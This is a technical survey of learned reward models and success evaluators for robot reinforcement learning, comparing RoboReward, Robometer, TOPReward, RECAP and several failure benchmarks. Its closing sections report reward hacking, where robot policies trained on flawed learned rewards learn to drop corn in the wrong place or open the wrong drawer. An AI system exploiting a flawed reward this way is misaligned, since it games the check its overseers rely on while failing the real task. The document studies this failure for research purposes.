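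Many recent systems have gone back to a fixed classifier, one for each task. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, still offered both kinds. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, HIL-SERL, which uses a classifier trained beforehand that gives a reward only when the task is complete. HIL-SERL combines this classifier with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a person who can take over the controls during practice. Robots trained this way learned to assemble parts of a computer and to flip an object in a pan, with nearly perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours.

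The problem with the green object still exists, but the demonstrations and corrections probably keep the robot close to situations the classifier was trained on, and the person watching would notice a strange pose. VICE's adversarial training can be unstable, so a fixed classifier is a reasonable choice when a person is there anyway. It is riskier for a robot that practises alone.

Two systems from autumn 2026 work in much the same way. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, because success looks different in each, and gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85. *WoVR+* (2026) has robots practise inside a learned simulation, where a classifier detects success from the combined picture from three cameras. In its training data, every frame from the first success onward is a positive example, while earlier frames and all frames from failed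 attempts are negative examples.

In *WoVR+*, once the classifier labels an attempt successful, the attempt keeps that label. This helps if the gripper later blocks the view, but it also lets a single wrong frame turn a failure into a success. If a classifier wrongly reports success in one frame in a thousand, and the errors are independent, an unsuccessful attempt of 200 frames has an 18% chance of earning the reward. Errors in neighbouring frames usually occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but a classifier that is 99.9% accurate per frame can still be much less accurate per attempt.

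A vision-language model can replace the trained classifier, but it has the same problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot. When an off-the-shelf model judged success, it often marked the task as complete too early, and the robot learned a much weaker policy. After the researchers used demonstrations to improve the model's written instructions, the robot did about as well as with a hand-defined test of success. Other researchers train one reward model for many tasks, and some have dropped yes-or-no rewards because *RoboReward* (2026) found that learned progress scores trained better policies.

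## Reward models that grade any task: RoboReward and Robometer

Each success classifier in the previous section recognised one goal, so a robot that had learned to push a mug onto a coaster needed a new classifier to learn to drape a cloth. A general-purpose reward model also takes the instruction as input, so one network can grade both tasks. Researchers usually build such a model by training a vision-language model further on robot recordings that already have grades.

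Nobody then has to photograph the finished task, but the model can infer the goal only from the wording of the request and what it learned in training about how such requests usually end.

### Four questions about one video

Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", and a video ends with the gripper holding the bowl just above the plate. A model could answer four different questions about this video.

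| Question | A sensible answer | Type of output |
|---|---|---|
| Is it done? | No | Success |
| How far along is it? | About 0.9 | Progress |
| Is it better than an attempt that never lifted the bowl? | Yes | Preference |
| How much reward can the robot still expect? | That depends on the robot | Value, or expected return |

The first three answers depend only on the video and the instruction. The fourth also depends on the policy, because a robot that only has to let go cleanly to succeed will probably fail if it usually tips the bowl over. SayCan's value function provided the fourth answer for short skills.

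Preferences are often the easiest to give. Someone who can't decide whether a failed attempt deserves a score of 0.3 or 0.5 may still be sure that it was better than another.

### A grade from 1 to 5

*RoboReward*, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published in January 2026, combines the first two questions. Its models take the video of a whole attempt and output one grade for how things stand at the end:

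- 1: nothing relevant to the task has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements.
- 4: the result is right except for one minor requirement.
- 5: the result meets every requirement.

The researchers chose this scale after an experiment with three simulated tasks. They trained models to predict a yes-or-no reward, a continuous progress score or a five-level one, and then trained policies on the predictions. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, but the learned yes-or-no reward did much worse. The five-level score worked as well as the continuous one, and people can apply it more consistently. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

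### Failures made from successful recordings

A model can't learn to grade failures without examples of them, and robot datasets contain few because people mostly record successful demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, the main source for RoboReward, has about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The researchers gave every demonstration they used a score of 5, then created examples of failure from these demonstrations in two ways.

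The first way keeps the video and changes the instruction. In one video, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction were "place pepper in the shelf", the same video would show partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If it were "clean the pot on the stove", the video would get a 1. A vision-language model describes each video, a language model writes new instructions to fit lower grades, and a final check discards examples whose grade doesn't match the scale. The second way keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, for instance while the pepper is still in the air.

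Real failures came from RoboArena, a collection of tests in which people scored robots' attempts from 0 to 100. The full training set had 45,072 examples. To see what the artificial failures contributed, the researchers trained the smaller of their two models, which has 4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of training data. The numbers below are mean absolute errors, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one.

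| Training of the 4B model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without artificial failures, training made the model worse overall, presumably because it learned to give a score of 5 to almost anything that looked like a demonstration. On RoboArena, however, the artificial failures made practically no difference.

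*RoboReward* attributes this to RoboArena's narrow coverage. All of RoboArena's attempts use one type of robot, so a model needs other examples to handle other robots. But the rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations and failures made by the same two methods, so the model also trained on the kind of failure in the test. In those failures, the robot moves competently towards some other goal, or towards the right one until the video stops. Real failures, such as a bowl slipping out of the gripper, look quite different. Both explanations are probably partly right, and measuring how much each contributes requires real failures from many robots, which later researchers collected.

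### Twenty-two models and one benchmark

The benchmark has 2,831 examples, and a person checked every grade. None of its original task descriptions appear in the training data. The researchers tested 22 models, including these seven.

| Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
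| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without further training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the orchestrator that checked whether each step was complete, came eleventh. All of these general-purpose models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The scores are averages, and errors varied widely between laboratories' recordings. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.40 on one set and 1.49 on another, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot.

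An average error doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes, either. A model that is one grade off in two attempts out of three has an average error of 0.67, and so does a model that grades five attempts out of six correctly but gives full marks to the sixth, a complete failure. The second model is much more dangerous as a reward, because the robot can learn to repeat that failure.

The researchers also used the grades to train a real WidowX arm on two tasks that were new to both the policy and the reward models. The robot got one reward at the end of each attempt and practised for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

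| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B came close to matching a person's yes-or-no rewards on the drawer task, with a gap of two trials out of 20, but not on the monkey task. Although a learned progress score beat a learned yes-or-no reward in simulation, a correct yes or no was still better than a five-level grade with errors.

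### Learning from comparisons

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the shortage of failures. Automatic robot runs produce plenty of real failures, but usually nobody has recorded how far each one got. If a robot lifts the bowl, drops it and picks it up again, it isn't obvious how much progress to assign to each frame, but a successful attempt at the same task was clearly better.

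The standard way to turn such comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952, which Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip. If a model gives attempts A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that A is the better one is

P(A is better than B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

With scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, the probability that A is better is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 82%. Training minimizes −log P for the attempt that was better. If A was better, the penalty is 0.20 and the scores change little. If B was better, the penalty is 1.70 and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

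Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. Such scores can rank attempts, but they don't show whether any of them finished the task. A robot that has to know when to stop needs a scale with a fixed value for a completed task.

Robometer's network takes both videos together, so it can compare details across them, and it outputs the probability that one is better directly rather than through the Bradley–Terry formula. Liang and colleagues also trained a version with Bradley–Terry and measured how well each version's final progress scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 and the Bradley–Terry version scored 0.33.

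The same network has two more outputs for each frame of a single video, a progress score from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is done. The progress score provides the fixed scale. Because all three outputs share one network, training it to compare attempts also improves the progress scores.

### A million recordings

The training data contains 1,059,370 recordings from 21 types of robot and people. Each pairing of a video with an instruction counts as one recording, so one execution filmed by two cameras can count twice. About 140,000 recordings come from collections that include failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

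Liang and colleagues form comparisons automatically in three ways. They pair a success with a failure on the same task, two recordings of different tasks with an instruction that fits only one, or a recording with a copy in which part runs backward, so that the robot seems to undo its work. ReWiND, the earlier model that SARM outperformed on T-shirts, used the same kind of reversal to train a small network on progress alone. Robo-Dopamine trains a vision-language model to estimate how much progress lies between two moments, and the model is meant to be given a picture of the goal as well.

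A controlled experiment measured the effects separately on simulated household tasks, using new tasks for testing. Each version trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations, and the last version also trained on 1,929 failures.

| Training | Agreement with the order of frames | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus failures | 0.98 | 0.92 |

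The first column measures how closely the score rises with time in successful videos. A model trained only on progress was nearly perfect at this but by far the worst at telling good attempts from bad ones. A robot that learns by trial and error needs to tell them apart because most of its early attempts are bad.

For demonstrations, Robometer still uses elapsed time as the progress label, even though this produced inconsistent labels for T-shirts. A large and varied dataset may average out some of the errors.

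### Forty-five wrong top grades

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward 4B on a real robot arm that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The reward model supplied the reward and ended the attempt when it detected success. After at most 45 minutes of practice, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

During practice, RoboReward gave its top grade 51 times, and 45 of those were wrong. It often gave the top grade when the robot had moved some other object. Robometer reported success 18 times and was right every time. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the corn had landed near the pot, so the robot went on to the lid. The robot trained with RoboReward learned to drop corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate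 stayed at 20%, compared with 70% with Robometer.

This is serious evidence against using RoboReward 4B as a reward, but the comparison isn't entirely even. RoboReward was trained to grade whole attempts, and here it had to judge unfinished ones repeatedly. As with the classifier in *WoVR+*, every extra check is another chance for a false success. The experiment didn't include the larger RoboReward 8B. The two counts also come from different attempts, since each robot learned from its own reward. A robot that gets full marks for moving the wrong object will make that mistake more often, which produces more wrong grades.

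On recordings of new scenes from three universities, Robometer reached a τ of 0.64 and RoboReward 4B reached 0.50. When trained only on RoboReward's data, Robometer reached 0.55, so its larger dataset contributed more to the lead than its method did. Ties may explain part of the remaining 0.05 gap, because a model with only five grades often gives two attempts the same grade, and ties add nothing to τ.

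### "Make coffee"

Robometer depends heavily on how complete the instruction is. In one example, the task was to make coffee, which involved picking up a pod, closing the lid and placing the cup. As the robot worked, the progress estimate rose steadily when the instruction was detailed, but stalled or fell when it was brief.

So the model can recognise progress through steps that someone has spelled out, but it doesn't reliably supply missing ones. Liang and colleagues suggest dividing long tasks into stages. For the corn and the lid, a vision-language model chose the stages, and Robometer's success output determined when to start the next one. This is similar to Gemini Robotics, except that a separate model does the checking. Even with stages, Robometer can't detect a weak grip until the bowl falls.

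### Using a model nobody trained for grading

Two other methods leave the vision-language model unchanged. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave a model the frames of a video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising numbers whether or not the robot achieved anything. Their method, GVL, therefore shuffles the frames so that the model has to judge each by its content, then puts the answers back in order. The first frame stays in place as an anchor, because a video of someone opening a drawer also looks plausible in reverse. Ma and colleagues also introduced the test of whether scores rise in the order of the frames, which they call value-order correlation. They ran GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and later results varied widely with the model. On one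 set of recordings, GVL scored 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.22 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B.

Those two figures come from *TOPReward* by Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), who suspected that small models interpret the videos well enough but are bad at writing numbers. Their method instead gives the model the video so far, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True". If the probability rises from 0.1% to 20%, the reward rises from −6.9 to −1.6. To get a progress curve, the method rescales the rewards so that the lowest in the video becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A failed attempt in which the probability never exceeds 0.5% then also reaches 1, so only the original rewards are useful for comparing attempts.

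With Qwen3-VL 8B, TOPReward raised the correlation on the same recordings from 0.22 to 0.87, slightly above Robometer's 0.84. On a new benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, it scored 0.94 and Robometer 0.86. Liang and colleagues, using their own recordings and a different correlation formula, measured 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer. Prompt format may explain part of the discrepancy, since Chen and colleagues found that the usual chat format can substantially lower TOPReward's scores. But RoboReward 8B also came first on its own team's benchmark, so ranking first on a benchmark built by the same team is weak evidence that a reward model is better in general.

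### Expected steps to success

Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, built its method RECAP around the fourth question. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), robots practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a success, and a large negative number at the end of a failure. In a successful attempt, the rewards from any moment onward therefore add up to minus the number of steps left. A value function learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction.

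The method then works out whether a stretch of movement helped. Its advantage is

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now),

where V is the predicted total. Suppose the value function expects 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = +50, so the robot has saved 50 steps. If it fumbled the shirt and now needs 420, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

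RECAP trains the VLA on all the movements, including the fumble. It adds "Advantage: positive" to the input if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The VLA learns what both kinds of movement look like, and in use its input always includes "Advantage: positive". When a person takes over to correct the robot, RECAP automatically labels those movements positive.

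Amin and colleagues compared the result, π∗0.6, with a version that had learned each task from demonstrations but had not practised it. On espresso and the hardest laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the hardest laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. On the T-shirt task, robots trained on the same data with two other methods folded far fewer shirts per hour.

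In another experiment, a person's labels added a condition to a vague goal. The researchers counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar faced up, and they chose a starting position from which the robot often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time, without any new demonstrations or corrections.

RECAP still needs people to judge each attempt, which Amin and colleagues list among its limitations. A model like RoboReward or Robometer could label the attempts instead. If it labeled a failed attempt a success, the error would extend beyond that one label, because the value function would learn to treat the movements leading up to the failure as progress.

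## Testing 27 evaluators on real robot failures

Before a model can replace the people who label a robot's attempts, researchers need to check how well it judges failures. Many tests use successful recordings, or failures made by cutting or relabelling successes. Guoqiang Liang (not the Anthony Liang of Robometer) and colleagues collected real failures for RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark they released in November 2026.

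The 1,117 videos show five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks, such as watering a plant or putting books back on a shelf. They come from RoboChallenge, a platform where learned policies control real robots, so nobody staged the failures. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt, and each camera's view counts as a separate video.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 "evaluators", their word for anything that judges a robot's work. Nineteen are specialized, including versions of Robometer, RoboReward, ProcVLM and TOPReward. Seven are general-purpose VLMs, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one, Jev 1.14, chooses between fixed answers. The researchers did not release a reward model with the benchmark, so they had none of their own to favour.

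### Credit that the robot can lose

To label an execution, annotators first list the conditions that earn credit and decide how long each credit lasts. A book on a shelf earns credit only while it stays there, but a required action still counts after the robot has finished it. The annotators then go through the video frame by frame and mark when the robot meets a condition, fails an attempt or undoes something. Models propose these events and people check them. Finally, a program turns the events into a score for every moment.

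In one execution, a robot puts a book on a shelf, and the score rises. After 19.6 seconds, it sweeps the book and the shelf off the table, and the score drops to 0. A score that only added up completed actions would have ended at 0.25. The two scoring methods give different final scores in more than a third of the executions.

The program also gives temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. This affects the results below, because an evaluator that never gave the credit has nothing to withdraw.

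### Four tests

Liang and colleagues built four tests around cases where a robot's behavior does not match what it achieves. For each test, they plotted nine evaluators' scores on one example.

In one failure, a robot moved a watering can as if to water a plant, but no water reached the plant. Claude Opus 5.5 and five other evaluators kept the robot's score the same or raised it afterward, and only three lowered it.

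**The wrong object or destination.** A robot picked up a product and released it into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. Several specialized evaluators' scores dipped when the robot let go, but only VLAC-Cut's ended near zero.

When the bookshelf fell, undoing the robot's earlier achievement, the scores from five of the nine evaluators dropped to 0.05 or below. Two evaluators' scores ended higher than they had been before the fall.

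An evaluator can give a successful task a low score if the camera misses the key step. In one example, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes the drawer. The front camera shows the whole task, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and never shows the bottle opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5 gave this execution a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. A robot that received the wrist-camera score as its reward would get almost nothing for doing the task correctly.

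### Picking the best attempt

The evaluators did best at comparing finished attempts. In 28 tasks, some attempts got further than others, and the researchers checked whether each evaluator gave its highest final score to the one that got furthest. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the right attempt 85% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 82%. Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, a large specialized model, both reached 75%. Choosing at random would succeed 44% of the time.

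TOPReward managed only 38%, probably because this version used its rescaled scores, which can reach 1 even for a failed attempt.

The researchers also measured how often each evaluator scored a failed execution as high as a typical success at the same task. Across 34 failures from the first two tests, Flora-Rewarder did this for only 3%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 6% and Robometer for 9%, but VLAC-Cut did it for half and another specialized model, VLAC-8B, for 72%.

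The best evaluators' final scores are also good enough for selecting training data. When the researchers kept the tenth of executions that Robometer scored highest, all were complete successes. With RoboReward, 93% were, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward did much better than in the bowl experiment, probably because here it graded only whole attempts, as it had in training.

RoboReward scores much worse at the same job on another benchmark. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) pairs successful executions with unsuccessful ones on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. The 4B version of RoboReward gave the successful execution a higher final score in only 28% of pairs. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the benchmark counts RoboReward's frequent ties as errors.

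### Missing the moment when progress is lost

A robot that learns from its reward at every moment needs accurate scores throughout a task, not just at the end. Liang and colleagues therefore examined all 17,381 one-second steps in which the labelled score changed, including 1,702 in which it dropped. They used the F1 score to measure how well each evaluator detected these drops. F1 is high only if an evaluator catches most of the drops and raises few false alarms.

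GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 from a single camera, 0.366, when it received the whole video at once. About 74% of the falls it reported were real, but it caught only 24% of the real ones. When it received two frames at a time and had to choose which was closer to the goal, it caught 36%, but only a third of the falls it reported were real. An evaluator that called every change a fall would have an F1 of 0.18. Several specialized models scored below that, and RoboReward-4B scored 0.072.

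The evaluators failed in different ways. RoboReward gave the same grade before and after 73% of the changes, because its five-grade scale is too coarse to reflect most of them. Most specialized models gave scores that fluctuated so much that the typical model's score fell in a quarter of the steps where the robot was making progress. Scores from VLMs that received the whole video rarely fell.

About half of the 1,702 falls occur when a failed attempt loses its temporary credit. An evaluator that gave no credit until the book was on the shelf would miss all of these, and that disagreement seems harmless. But VLMs that received whole videos also missed most of the more obvious setbacks, catching only 12% to 39% of the 704 falls that followed a drop or a failed release.

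Wrong destinations were even harder to detect. Of the 54 falls after a robot put something in the wrong place, the VLMs caught at most 6% from whole videos and 35% from pairs of frames. The specialized models responded more often, but none caught more than half. Putting a product in a basket looks like success unless the evaluator checks the instruction, whereas a dropped object looks like a setback in any task.

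The results for lost achievements are less certain because the benchmark contains only 66 of them, from seven executions. Robometer detected 55% and RoboReward detected none.

### Does the evaluator check the instruction?

Liang and colleagues took footage of moments when a robot had finished part of a task, then changed the instruction to ask for only that part. The same footage should then receive a higher score. The VLMs scored it higher in 68% to 90% of cases, but the four Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%.

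Liu and colleagues made smaller changes. They kept the video of a successful execution but replaced one detail of its instruction, such as the object or the action, so the two no longer matched. The evaluator should report more progress under the original instruction than under the altered one.

| Evaluator | Original preferred when the action changed | Original preferred when the object changed |
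|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 95% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 61% |
| Robometer-4B | 85% | 54% |

Robometer was therefore only slightly better than chance at telling whether the robot had handled the requested object. GPT-6.1 Sol's 61% partly reflects ties, which made up another 11% of cases. A robot can't learn to pick the right object during training if the reward is almost the same for the wrong one.

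### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Value-order correlation, the common test, measures whether a progress estimate rises in the order of the frames. This makes sense for a demonstration in which a person works steadily towards the goal. But a clock that ignores the video also rises steadily, so it gets a perfect correlation of 1.000.

If evaluators are scored by how well their progress estimates correlate with time, an accurate evaluator can score lower than one that only tracks elapsed time. Suppose a robot has to put two books on a shelf. It places one, knocks it off, puts it back and then places the second. At five evenly spaced moments, the true progress is 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An evaluator that outputs exactly these values has a correlation of only 0.76 with time, because its estimate correctly drops when the robot knocks the book off.

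The table compares this measure with two others from RRM-Bench-1K: Kendall's τ, calculated on the ranking of final scores within each task, and F1 on falls. The VLMs received whole videos.

| Evaluator | Correlation with frame order | Ranking of attempts (τ) | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
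| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

VLAC-Cut has the lowest correlation with frame order in this table, but it detects falls better than any other specialized model. RoboReward-4B scores reasonably well in the first column but is nearly useless in the last. The first and last columns agree more closely among the seven VLMs, so correlation with frame order has some value, but it can't show whether an evaluator is tracking progress on the task or only the passage of time.

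Liu and colleagues test whether an evaluator tracks progress or only elapsed time by playing a successful video forward and then backward. The evaluator's score should rise in the first half and fall in the second. They average the score's correlation with the expected trend in each half, so an evaluator that only tracks time gets 0 because its score keeps rising and the two correlations cancel out. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 99 out of 100 on ordinary frame order and 96 on this test, and Robometer scored 86 and 89. RoboReward-4B dropped from 83 to 44, and a large version of TOPReward dropped from 94 to 25.

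A reversed video is easier to recognize than a real setback. Robometer was trained on videos with reversed parts, which may explain why it did so well on this test but detected real falls poorly.

### Did the repair work?

Liu and colleagues also recorded what happens after a mistake. People steered the robots through the same initial error with three different endings. The robot either carried on without fixing the error, fixed it, or tried to fix it and failed. An evaluator passed only if its score moved in the right direction at every stage.

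GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33% of the time, Robometer 25% and RoboReward-4B 3%. A version of Robo-Dopamine that had also received a demonstration of each task did best, at 39%. An evaluator that guessed each direction by coin flip would pass about 17% of the time. Several evaluators raised their scores when the robot started a repair but often didn't lower them when the repair failed.

The test is somewhat too strict. It requires the score to rise during a repair that later fails, so an evaluator that correctly predicts the failure early on doesn't pass.

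Results on the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026 are more encouraging for models trained for a single task. The benchmark contains 3,156 executions by one type of robot, which handled parcels or scanned and stored medicine bottles. People marked the exact frames of errors such as empty grasps and drops. The progress labels used in training fall during those frames and rise again afterwards. Like Liang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues object that scoring estimates by their correlation with frame order can penalize a correctly predicted fall, so they compare the estimates with the labelled progress instead.

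Their model and SARM both trained on labelled mistakes, and on the bottle task they were off by an average of 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively. But mistakes take up only about 3% of the labelled frames in this task and appear in only 26 of the 316 test executions, so a model could miss many of them and still have a low average error. Every execution also ended in success, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would recognize a task the robot never completed.

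### When no camera shows the answer

More than a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K don't show enough to judge the whole task. The researchers compared many of these with a better view of the same execution, and 24 of 26 evaluators were less accurate with the poorer view.

The benchmark also included 22 videos in which the task wasn't visible. When comparing pairs of frames, six of the seven VLMs still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps. When the VLMs received the whole video, their scores hardly changed, which is sensible if there is nothing to see. The benchmark still counted this as wrong, because the robot was making progress out of view.

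None of the 27 evaluators had a way to indicate insufficient evidence. For the VLMs, this was partly because the prompt for pairs of frames required them to choose "closer" or "further" even if the images were ambiguous. It is unclear whether they would identify a useless view if they were allowed to answer "I can't tell". The specialized models return a score whatever the camera shows, so their designers would have to add that option.

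More cameras help. On a subset filmed by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared pairs of moments using all three views. The four Robo-Dopamine models and one other specialized model did better with three cameras than with a single good view, even when the main camera of the three had a poor view. But their judgments depended on which camera the researchers treated as the main one.

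### Agreement with human raters

RRM-Bench-1K measures evaluators against written conditions, but people also care about things nobody wrote down. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three evaluators, ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL (run on GPT-5), with people's opinions of real executions. They used 723 tasks from RoboArena, each with two to six attempts that a person had scored, and counted how often each evaluator put two attempts in the same order as the person.

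On pick-and-place tasks, the evaluators agreed with the person in 72% to 77% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

Two examples suggest that evaluators can overlook a robot's mistakes. In one, the request was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three evaluators kept raising their scores. In the other, the request didn't say to avoid spills, leaving that to common sense. The robot spilled some nuts beside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and two of the three evaluators continued to report progress.

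Tian and colleagues added up an evaluator's rewards over the whole attempt instead of using the last one, which may have made the evaluators look worse than they are. Suppose one robot makes steady progress and gets scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, for a total of 5.5. Another reaches 0.6 in the first frame and stays stuck there for all ten, for a total of 6.0. The failed attempt gets the higher total even though the evaluator judged both correctly. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using final scores. The decline from simple to difficult tasks is still informative, though the tool-use result rests on only 47 tasks.

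### The argument for collecting failures

Tian and colleagues blame the excessive optimism on a lack of examples of failure. Language models can easily produce millions of bad answers, which people can read immediately. A robot has to act out each failure in real time and may break something, and laboratories usually throw the recording away because they want robots to imitate successes. Demonstrations altered to look like failures are a poor substitute for real ones. Tian and colleagues want companies and laboratories to publish the failures they already have.

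Tian and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that the many accidents in VLMs' training data don't show which robot behaviors people would reject. Even an evaluator that reports its uncertainty must be tested on failures to find out how often it wrongly approves them. Hand-written rules, such as formulas in signal temporal logic, would avoid learned rewards altogether, but they are hard to write for everything a robot might encounter.

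Tian and colleagues are least convincing when they respond to the objection that the evaluators may fail because they lack touch and sound. They argue that people judge the same behavior well without these. However, RoboArena's raters probably watched the robots in person and saw more than the cameras did. The results on poor camera views also suggest that missing information is a large part of the problem, and more failure videos from the same badly placed camera wouldn't fix it.

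To support their argument, they gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little difference.
- Descriptions with videos of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place.
- Adding a reward for every moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

Those moment-by-moment rewards came from GVL, not a person. The researchers had GVL score two attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that matched the person's judgment of which was better, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

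This shows that one model can use failure videos, but not that failures in particular are what models lack. Tian and colleagues did not compare them with videos of successes, so some of the gain could come from seeing any attempt at the task. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test. Most importantly, they did not train a reward model on failures, although their argument supports doing so.

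VLAC-Cut did train on failures and recoveries. In RRM-Bench-1K, it had the best F1 on falls of any specialized model with one camera, but it scored half of the failed executions in the first two tests as highly as a success. This suggests that a model can learn to recognize a drop without learning to check the destination.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected failures on a much larger scale for *RoboFailAtlas*. They ran π0.5 in simulation and kept 124,354 executions of 85 tasks, about 70% of them failures. For 29,500 of these, they recorded what went wrong, when, and whether the robot recovered. A reward model trained on these detailed records estimated progress with an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for RoboReward-4B and 0.34 for Robometer.

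That is a large improvement, but the test used new executions of the same 50 simulated tasks that the model had trained on, while RoboReward and Robometer had not trained on those tasks. A version that learned only progress and success, without the descriptions of what went wrong, was slightly more accurate, at 0.09. Zhao and colleagues didn't report a version trained only on successful executions of these tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from including failures and how much came from training on the test tasks.

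## Training against a learned success measure: the wrong drawer

RRM-Bench-1K tests evaluators on recordings, so it can't show how their mistakes affect a robot in training, which repeats whatever earned a high score. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the Luo and Xu behind HIL-SERL) measured this effect on a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. With Robometer as the reward, the robot learned to open the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often, by about the same amount.

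They call this second outcome a wrong-object failure. The robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, and the task fails.

### More right drawers and more wrong ones

In the simulated cabinet, the upper drawer is already partly open. An execution succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer ends up less open than that and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so the researchers could count outcomes without relying on Robometer, which received only eight camera frames and the instruction.

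The policy had learned from demonstrations, without any reward model. Before further training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run consisted of 5,040 practice attempts, each rewarded once, at the end. In five runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task was done. In five others, it was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Every trained policy then made 512 test attempts, with the same random seeds across policies.

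The table shows the changes in percentage points. It includes two further rewards, with three runs each.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

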